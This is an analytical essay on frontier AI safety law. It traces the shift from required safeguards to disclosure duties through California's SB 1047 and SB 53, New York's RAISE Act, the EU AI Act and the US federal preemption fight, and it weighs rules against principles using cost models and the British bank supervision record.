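# From prescriptive rules to principles and public disclosure in frontier AI safety governance

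## Rules, principles and duties to disclose

Frontier AI safety governance is the body of laws, company policies and voluntary agreements that aim to limit severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some laws define "severe" fairly precisely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. It might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

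A government that wants to reduce such risks can specify the safeguards developers must have, or the conditions under which they must stop work. Or it can let developers choose their own safeguards and require them to document and publish those choices, report on risks and incidents, and be accountable for what they say. In recent years, laws and company policies have mostly moved towards the second approach. The shift is incomplete, and several 2026 measures add audits and binding requirements.

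### Models, developers and documents

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current models can do. Laws need a more precise definition, and lawmakers have usually based it on the amount of computing used in training. The California Legislature's definition requires more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify what it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that computing is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk.

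A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They would rather regulate the companies at the frontier, identified for instance by their yearly spending on AI research.

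A *frontier developer* is a company that trains frontier models. Under SB 53, a company becomes one as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. If the company and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has most of the heavier duties, so a company's duties depend on its revenue as well as its models.

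A *safeguard* is any measure that reduces risk: protecting a model from theft, say, or blocking dangerous requests from users.

A *safety framework* is a document setting out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues listed the typical contents as capability thresholds, a commitment to test for dangerous capabilities, the safety measures required if tests found any, and a commitment to pause if the developer could not put those measures in place. The ten topics that SB 53 requires large developers to cover in their frameworks do not include a commitment to pause.

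A *model report* covers a single model's capabilities, the tests that the developer ran, and the safeguards. Companies call it a system card or model card. California's term is "transparency report", and a system card with the required contents qualifies as one.

### Specificity, subject and force

"Principles-based", "light-touch" and "voluntary" concern three separate questions about regulation, but people who argue about AI regulation often apply these labels to a whole law as if they were points on one scale.

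Rules and principles differ in how specific they are. A **rule** fixes in advance what a developer must do, so a regulator can check compliance with little judgement. A **principle** states an aim, such as reasonable care, and leaves the means to be judged case by case. (Legal writers often call a principle a "standard", which can be confusing because engineers use that word for detailed technical specifications.) In an example from Schuett and colleagues, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Policymakers set the limit when they draft the rule, whereas the principle leaves the driver to judge what speed is reasonable on the road and someone else to decide afterwards whether the driver was right.

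Most real requirements fall between these poles. One possible rule for AI, suggested by Schuett and colleagues, would require developers to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release. This is far more specific than "AI systems should be safe", but it leaves open which tests to run, how hard to try to elicit those capabilities, and what result counts as dangerous. A more specific version would name the test protocol. Schuett and colleagues therefore assign a degree of specificity to each requirement separately, and consider it an oversimplification to describe a whole regime as specific or unspecific. In their own proposals, the duty to have a safety framework stays abstract for now, the duty to protect models from theft sits near the middle, and duties to report information are "quite specific".

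A requirement can govern a company's conduct directly, as when a law demands a particular lock on a particular door. **Management-based regulation** instead governs how a company manages itself, by requiring it to analyse its own risks and to write and follow its own plan for them. A **disclosure duty** requires the company to publish or report information, whatever conduct that information describes.

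Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat "management-based" as roughly synonymous with "principle-based", while others think the labels differ in substance. The latter seem right, at least for AI. A legislature can require a plan and specify precisely that it cover ten topics and be reviewed every year, without setting a level of safety that the plan must achieve. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities, because some of the risk doesn't depend on the properties of a given model. Their examples are the handling of secret algorithms and monitoring for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems.

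Requirements differ in how they bind a company. A company may make a voluntary promise, which it keeps only to protect its reputation or because it thinks it should. A law or contract may penalize the company for breaking that promise, while still leaving it to decide what to promise. Or a statute may impose the requirement directly, whether or not the company has promised anything.

### Protecting model weights, written four ways

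The *weights* of a model are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them has the model. Schuett and colleagues explain that a thief could bypass the developer's protections and use the model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost of training it. Nearly everyone agrees that developers should guard their weights. A lawmaker could write this requirement in at least four ways. The wordings below are illustrations, except for the principle, which is close to European law.

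| Form | Wording | Who decides what is enough | How to show a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Encrypt the weights, and let nobody copy them without approval from two named officers | The lawmaker or regulator, in advance | Find a copy with fewer than two approvals, or an unencrypted file |
| Principle | Ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model | The developer at first, then a regulator or court | Argue from evidence that the protection was inadequate |
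| Duty to have a plan | Assess how someone could steal the weights, write a plan against it, and follow the plan | The developer | Find that there is no plan, or that practice departed from it |
| Duty to publish the plan | Publish a description of your protections for the weights | The developer | Find that the description is missing, late or false |

Suppose now that an employee copies the weights of an unreleased model to a personal drive, with approval from one officer.

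An inspector can determine whether a developer complied with the rule by reading the access log, regardless of whether the drive ever left the building. A developer that collected both signatures has complied, even if the second officer signs everything she is given.

A breach of the principle takes more argument to prove. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A regulator would have to show what "adequate" protection required of this developer at the time. That means establishing which attackers the developer should have expected, what its peers were doing and what better controls would have cost. The copied file is evidence of a violation but not proof, because adequate protection can still fail, and a developer can also violate the principle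 without ever having lost a file.

European law lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code's security measures include keeping intruders out of the network, protecting unreleased model parameters, and guarding against insider threats. The appropriate measures depend on a specified "Security Goal". A regulator could at least use this list to ask a developer what it had done about insider threats.

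Under a duty to have a plan, whether the developer is in breach depends on what it wrote. If the plan banned personal drives, the plan and the log together prove the breach. If the plan said nothing about drives, or allowed one officer to approve a copy, there is no breach. A regulator needs access to the plan and to internal records to tell these cases apart, and outsiders will see neither. Lawmakers can recover some control by requiring an "adequate" plan, but that reintroduces a principle, and with it the argument over what counts as adequate.

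A bare duty to publish does even less to constrain the employee who steals model weights on a drive, because the theft itself doesn't breach the duty. The developer's published description could breach it, if it said that no employee acting alone could copy the weights. The advantage of publication is that anyone can read the description, compare it with those of other developers, and complain if it lacks detail.

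California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The copied file is therefore a violation in California if the developer's framework ruled out such copying, and probably not otherwise. A drawback is that a precise framework is easier to breach than a vague one. Developers may also redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, which is sensible but means that the passages on weights may be among the least informative. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the full text for five years.

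SB 53 is nonetheless strict about paperwork. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, and the required contents include even the languages the model supports. After a material change to its framework, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These are clear rules, and an official could enforce most of them by checking dates. But no provision requires developers to encrypt anything, and the statute leaves the strength of their security entirely up to them.

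A principles-based rule can therefore be binding, as the European duty of adequate cybersecurity is. The code of practice that fills in this duty is much more detailed but voluntary, and a developer that declines the code must still meet the duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool to help industry comply with the act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods.

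Voluntary texts are often more specific than binding ones. Schuett and colleagues observe that regulations add detail to statutes and technical standards add detail to regulations, so the standards, which are not binding by themselves, are more specific than the law they build on. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and does not build on a binding text. The government plans to use it to help create a global technical standard with baseline security requirements. Whether a regime is voluntary therefore does not show how exacting it is, and a company bound by law may still have chosen all its own safeguards.

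### What it takes to be accountable

Supporters of disclosure usually say that it makes developers accountable. The California Legislature found that greater transparency "can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust". Whether that is true depends on what accountability means, and people use the word for almost any good quality in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens proposed a much narrower meaning that one can test for.

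Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a *forum*, a specific audience such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. It has three stages. First, the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. Second, the forum can question the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Third, the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

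Several details of this account matter for AI developers. Being held to account differs from merely providing information because consequences must be possible, though nobody has to impose them. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity that ruins a career, and may come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement typically cannot punish it and relies on a parliament that can put pressure on the minister. A body that only investigates can therefore be part of a working arrangement if someone who can impose consequences pays attention to its findings.

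Bovens states explicitly that transparency alone is not accountability, because no particular forum necessarily scrutinizes published information. A safety framework on a website is addressed to everyone, but it may have no readers with the duty or the means to respond. It is also mostly about future conduct, whereas accountability in his sense concerns past conduct. The framework becomes relevant to accountability when someone compares it with what the developer later did.

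It is harder to judge whether voluntary frameworks provide accountability. Bovens allows the actor's obligation to be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so accountability does not require a statute. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward and not be free to give any account it likes. A developer that can rewrite its framework whenever it becomes inconvenient seems closer to having that freedom.

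His article concerned public officials and agencies, but the scheme also applies fairly easily to companies, since the actor can be an organisation and the forum need not be its boss or owner. For each audience, the scheme raises three questions: can they learn what the developer did, can they judge it, and can they bring about consequences for the developer?

Governments seem best placed to learn about the risks and to impose consequences. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, which the public has no right to see, of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. It is less certain that governments can judge what they learn. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that most of the relevant expertise is in AI companies.

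Competitors are probably the most capable judges of a rival's safeguards, but they see mainly what the rival publishes, and the rival owes them no explanation. They cannot sue under SB 53 when a rival violates its own framework. They can match a rival's good practice or drop a practice when the rival does, but the second response weakens safety further.

The public can read the frameworks and model reports, apart from any redactions, but questioning developers about them is harder. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to give people a way to communicate with it, but does not require it to answer them. Only the Attorney General can seek the statute's penalties, so people who dislike what they read have to work through officials, journalists, customers or elections.

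## How lawmakers moved from required safeguards to required disclosure

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have governed their conduct as well as their paperwork. It passed both houses at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Later state laws reuse many of its mechanisms, so starting with this bill makes it easiest to see what they left out.

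### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, plus some expensive fine-tuned versions. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight, by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

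Some duties began before training. The developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative of the model that the developer itself controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that described, among other things, when it would shut the model down.

The developer wrote this protocol itself, but had to meet a standard set by the state. The protections, if they worked, had to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The requirements had to be clear enough for a third party to tell easily whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to implement the protocol as written, review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

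Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited release. It also prohibited the developer from using the model internally, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but did not define "unreasonable". The considerations were the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the developer compared on both counts with developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed risks. None was conclusive, so a developer that matched its competitors would have had a good argument but could still have lost.

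From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report. The bill would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the compute thresholds. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

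The Attorney General could sue for damages and injunctions. The state could seek civil penalties for unsafe development only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that merely filed a poor protocol risked a court order but not a fine. The power to seek an injunction was probably more important, since it let the state ask a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt.

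### The veto and SB 53

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California should regulate AI before a catastrophe happens, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted a solution based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

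TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that the state would convene experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop workable guardrails. Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's main author, then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

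| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own plan | Write, publish and implement; must be good enough to satisfy reasonable care | Write, publish and comply; must cover ten topics | Kept, without the standard |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Kept, mostly slower |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | Dropped |
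| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No; the developer describes its use of third parties | Dropped |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | Added |
| Risk from internal use | Same bar as for release | Summaries of risk assessments to the state | Replaced |

Some of the surviving duties narrowed more than the table shows. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft of model weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover employees responsible for assessing or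 managing the risk of critical safety incidents, though other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 does not fix the defect that Newsom had emphasised. Its compute and revenue thresholds would exempt a small company with a dangerous specialised model from most or all of its duties. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. The duties also don't depend on whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting. Perhaps Newsom thought a crude threshold was acceptable for triggering mainly reporting, but not for triggering a ban. That would be a coherent position, but he didn't state it in his veto message.

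### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York made the same change with a single law. In June 2025, the legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Although its main section was titled "Transparency requirements", it required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" and barred them from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploying" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill had no audit or shutdown requirement, so it was already lighter than SB 1047.

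Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

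The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the original article, with much of the new text copied from California law.

| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safeguards | Implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Describe safeguards in a published framework and comply with it |
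| Deployment | Not allowed at unreasonable risk | Not allowed without a current disclosure statement on file |
| Test results | Keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Supervision | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues |

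The deployment row shows the shift most clearly. Both versions restrict when a developer may operate a frontier model in New York. The first based the restriction on how dangerous the model was. The second requires a large developer to have filed a statement of its owners, addresses and contact people, and to have paid its share of the new office's costs.

The final law is still somewhat stronger than California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several important provisions of the original bill survived, including the 72-hour deadline. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics, a phrase SB 53 does not include. The Department of Financial Services can also make rules, which could matter a great deal if it uses them to require more informative frameworks. An office funded by the developers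 and housed in a financial regulator at least has a budget and a tradition of supervision to draw on.

### Europe, Washington and London

The European Union kept its duties on conduct. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Under the duty to mitigate, a provider must reduce the risk as well as describe its approach, although the Act sets no figure for how far the risk must fall.

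The 2025 Code of Practice turns these broad duties into a process. A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework and a report on each model, and sends them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The developer specifies which levels of systemic risk it will accept, and continues to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. This resembles the bar on release in SB 1047, except that the developer decides which risks are acceptable. The code calls for less publication than California does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

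Europe is therefore a mixed case, with binding duties on conduct and documents that go mainly to the regulator.

The main federal change in the United States was the loss of a disclosure duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had directed the government to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The United Kingdom never had a statute of this kind. Its government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had introduced no frontier AI bill by September 2026.

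### Rules to principles, or conduct to disclosure?

The American statutes moved largely from principles to rules, although people often describe the change the other way around. The core of SB 1047 was a set of principles about reasonable care, unreasonable risk and appropriate safeguards. It also contained some clear rules, such as the annual audit and the 72-hour deadline, but it didn't prescribe a particular test, filter or security system. SB 53 replaced these principles with precise rules about documents. Hochul complained that the RAISE Act was too vague, and the legislature responded by replacing its vague safety duties with specific disclosure duties.

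SB 1047 already used management-based regulation, since it relied on a protocol that the developer wrote, published and had to follow. The main change in 2025 was that the state no longer set a minimum for what the protocol had to achieve.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives substantial help with making a pathogen, and that users can easily bypass the model's filter for such requests. The developer's framework requires a filter but doesn't say how well it must work. The developer releases the model and publishes an honest summary of the results.

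Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release by arguing that the risk was unreasonable. The company's compliance with its own protocol would have counted in its favor but would not have decided the case. New York's original bill would have allowed much the same action. Under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, the company has probably broken no duty, since it did what it said it would do and told the truth about it. In Europe, the AI Office could argue that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, even if the company had never signed the code.

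"From governing conduct to governing disclosure" is a better description, though SB 53 still governs conduct indirectly by requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks. In the example above, a company that had promised an effective filter could be in violation. SB 53 also adds to the duties in other laws, so a person injured by a model can still try to sue for ordinary negligence. They can do so only after the injury, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state act before it. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not enact a duty to take such care.

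The phrase "rules to principles" may suit company policies better, since early safety frameworks promised to pause under conditions fixed in advance.

### Expert advice or industry pressure

One explanation for the shift is that lawmakers learned from experts. Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and the state's working group produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which favoured transparency. In SB 53, the Legislature credited the group with "sound principles". On this explanation, it was too early to write a standard of care for a technology that few officials understood, so it made sense to gather information first. SB 53's incident reports and annual review of whether its definitions are out of date fit that aim.

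The other account is that industry got rid of the provisions it disliked. The Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the politics fairly well. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, thanked Newsom for the veto and claimed that the bill would have stifled innovation. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the veto a forfeited opportunity in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes in New York came after pressure from technology companies conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

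Both accounts fit the sequence of events, but the details favour the lobbying account. If the veto had mainly reflected the concerns in Newsom's message, the replacement should have dealt with small models and high-risk uses, and it did not. The provisions that disappeared were the most burdensome to developers: the bar on release, the audit and the exposure to damages. In New York, the maximum penalties also fell by a factor of ten.

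Lobbying explains the additions less well than the removals. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on each new model and to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, neither of which SB 1047 required. A legislature that only wanted to please industry could have passed nothing. It seems most likely that industry pressure strongly influenced what lawmakers removed, and that the experts supplied a replacement that both Wiener and Newsom could accept. The two influences are hard to separate completely, since a working group may recommend disclosure partly because it expects that stronger duties won't pass.

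Another, more mundane explanation for New York's shift is that states wanted their laws to match. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a state-led American approach in the absence of federal legislation. Similar laws are easier to comply with, and they may be easier to defend against the charge that state laws form an unworkable patchwork. That charge was becoming urgent when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, eight days after President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws. The timing suggests that the order influenced her but doesn't prove it.

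### The contest over federal preemption

SB 53 includes a clause under which the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts, or displaces, it. Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

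The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace some state AI laws.

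None of these measures is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the argument by Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. Pressure may still work without a court victory. Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI over its 2024 AI Act. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. Butler's group said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's law didn't specifically target frontier developers, but the change was similar to New York's.

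The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their draft in June and reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

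California and New York had retreated to these same subjects. The clause would also hinder states that want to go further, for instance by adding external audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" appears to exempt duties that a state has already enacted, but a court might have to decide whether a tougher version of an old duty counts as new.

The politics changed in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced the bar with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. On 22 November the National Governors Association called for the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope,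 and for states to keep control over how people use AI in fields that states already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division would protect state laws on consumers, workers and children, but it may not protect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risk.

The sides were still far apart at a debate in Washington on 1 December, which Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted one national standard, arguing that differing state definitions and requirements are expensive, especially for small companies. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks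 that cross state lines but objected to the three-year bar, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to reintroduce his bill, which would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. If it adopts a federal minimum standard, someone will have to decide which state laws exceed it. That could be difficult when a state demands faster incident reports than the federal law but, unlike the federal law, requires no audit.

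## The case for principles and the case for rules

California officials can check whether a developer published its safety framework on time, but SB 53 gives them no power to require that the framework be good. Whether lawmakers should require more depends partly on whether anyone yet knows enough to specify what to require. Legal scholars studied this problem long before frontier AI existed, and their analysis helps identify which facts matter to the decision.

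### Paying to decide early or late

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between a rule and a principle (a "standard", in his terms) as a choice between working out what people must do once, in advance, and working it out case by case. Rules therefore take more work to write than principles but less to apply. When the same question comes up thousands of times, answering it once in a rule takes less work overall. When it comes up rarely, or differs each time, lawmakers who write a rule may waste effort on cases that never arise.

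Kaplow separated this question from how detailed a law should be. People often complain that rules forbid harmless conduct and permit harmful conduct. Lawmakers can reduce both problems if they are willing to pay for writing a more detailed rule.

Suppose a rule costs 20 a year to keep current and 1 each time someone applies it, while a principle costs 4 a year and 3 per application. With *n* applications a year, the rule costs 20 + *n* and the principle costs 4 + 3*n*, so the two cost the same when *n* is 8.

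| Invented case | Rule, per year | Principle, per year | Rule is cheaper above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 20 + *n* | 4 + 3*n* | 8 applications |
| Fast change doubles the rule's upkeep | 40 + *n* | 4 + 3*n* | 18 applications |
| Practice settles and upkeep falls | 5 + *n* | 4 + 3*n* | 0.5 applications |

Suppose six developers each release two models a year, and someone must judge the safeguards on each release, so the rule or principle is applied 12 times a year. Under the starting assumptions, the rule costs 32 and the principle costs 40. With fast change, the rule costs 52 and the principle is cheaper. Having few developers and rapid change therefore both favour principles, but rules could become cheaper within a few years if practice settles.

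The choice also depends on what counts as one application of a requirement. A requirement about who may copy model weights could apply thousands of times a day, and a rule would then take less work overall than a principle, even if keeping it up to date took a great deal of work. This is one reason to expect rules on access to weights long before rules on whether a model is safe to release.

These sums cover only the cost of writing and applying the law, not the harm from wrong conduct, which is likely to matter far more for frontier AI. Suppose each wrong decision does harm of 1,000 in the same invented units. At 12 applications a year, the rule loses its starting advantage of 8 if it produces one more wrong decision per 1,500 applications than the principle does. The important question is therefore which form leads developers to make fewer wrong decisions. An outdated rule can mislead every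 developer at once until somebody amends it, whereas under a principle each developer makes its own mistakes, probably more often in its own favour.

The sums also depend on everyone knowing the costs. In practice a developer knows what a safeguard would cost it and a regulator mostly doesn't, so the developer can exaggerate that cost when arguing over what is "reasonable". A principle also looks cheapest when nobody applies it. A government that hires no one to judge developers' conduct saves the 3 per application, but it gets nothing for the 4.

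### Principles under close oversight

Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments begin with principles for frontier AI and make them more specific over time. For example, a law might require a developer to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and the developer might comply by adopting a high-quality safety framework. They thought a few duties, such as reporting, could be rules from the start. Otherwise, they warned against too much detail, even in voluntary standards, because a premature requirement could fail to reduce risk and still hinder beneficial uses.

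This proposal involves close oversight. Regulators could investigate developers and would have wide discretion to correct what they found. They might require a *safety case* before each deployment, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent bodies would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. Governments would also urgently hire people who could judge all this, eventually without outside help.

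Schuett and colleagues named three conditions that would favour starting with rules: adequate safety measures already exist and policymakers can describe them, people outside the developers can innovate on safety about as well, or legal certainty is a main goal. Such rules might specify permitted training procedures, list capabilities that models must not have, or cap training compute. The researchers acknowledged that American nuclear regulation roughly followed this order, starting with concrete rules and later taking a more principle-based approach. Principles therefore don't have to come first, although the nuclear regulator had in-house experts to write its early rules.

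### British banks before 2008

The United Kingdom tried principles with much weaker oversight. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks until 2013, required the firms it regulated to follow eleven broad principles, including controlling their affairs responsibly and keeping adequate financial resources. In 2007 it announced that it would rely more on principles and less on detailed rules. That September, depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended heavily on short-term borrowing.

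The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of the bank and reported in 2008 that supervisors had engaged with the bank too little, kept poor records and set it no programme for reducing its risks. Adair Turner, the FSA's new chairman, published a broader review in 2009. He found that supervisors had concentrated on whether banks had suitable systems, processes and reporting lines, and had seldom challenged their business strategies. They had assumed that a bank's board and managers were better placed than a regulator to judge its risks. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA again criticised its own supervision, and explained that it could not punish executives merely for making bad decisions.

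Principles alone do not explain the crash. The FSA also had a very long rulebook, and the detailed, numerical international capital rules let banks hold far too little capital. American regulators relied more on detailed rules, and American banks failed too. After the crisis, Britain broke up the FSA, but the regulators that replaced it kept broad principles and supervised large firms more intensively.

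Turner's finding about systems and reporting lines applies fairly well to AI. An official who reads a safety framework can confirm that the company has a risk committee and a testing schedule without learning whether its newest model is dangerous. The comparison is weaker on scale, because the FSA supervised tens of thousands of firms, whereas a frontier AI regulator would supervise a handful and could know each of them closely. But bank supervisors could draw on long records of loans and losses, which AI regulators don't have. Officials who deal with only five or six companies may also come to see the world as those companies do, or hope to work for them.

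### Seven assumptions, two years on

Schuett and colleagues listed seven assumptions behind their advice and conceded that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them was doubtful.

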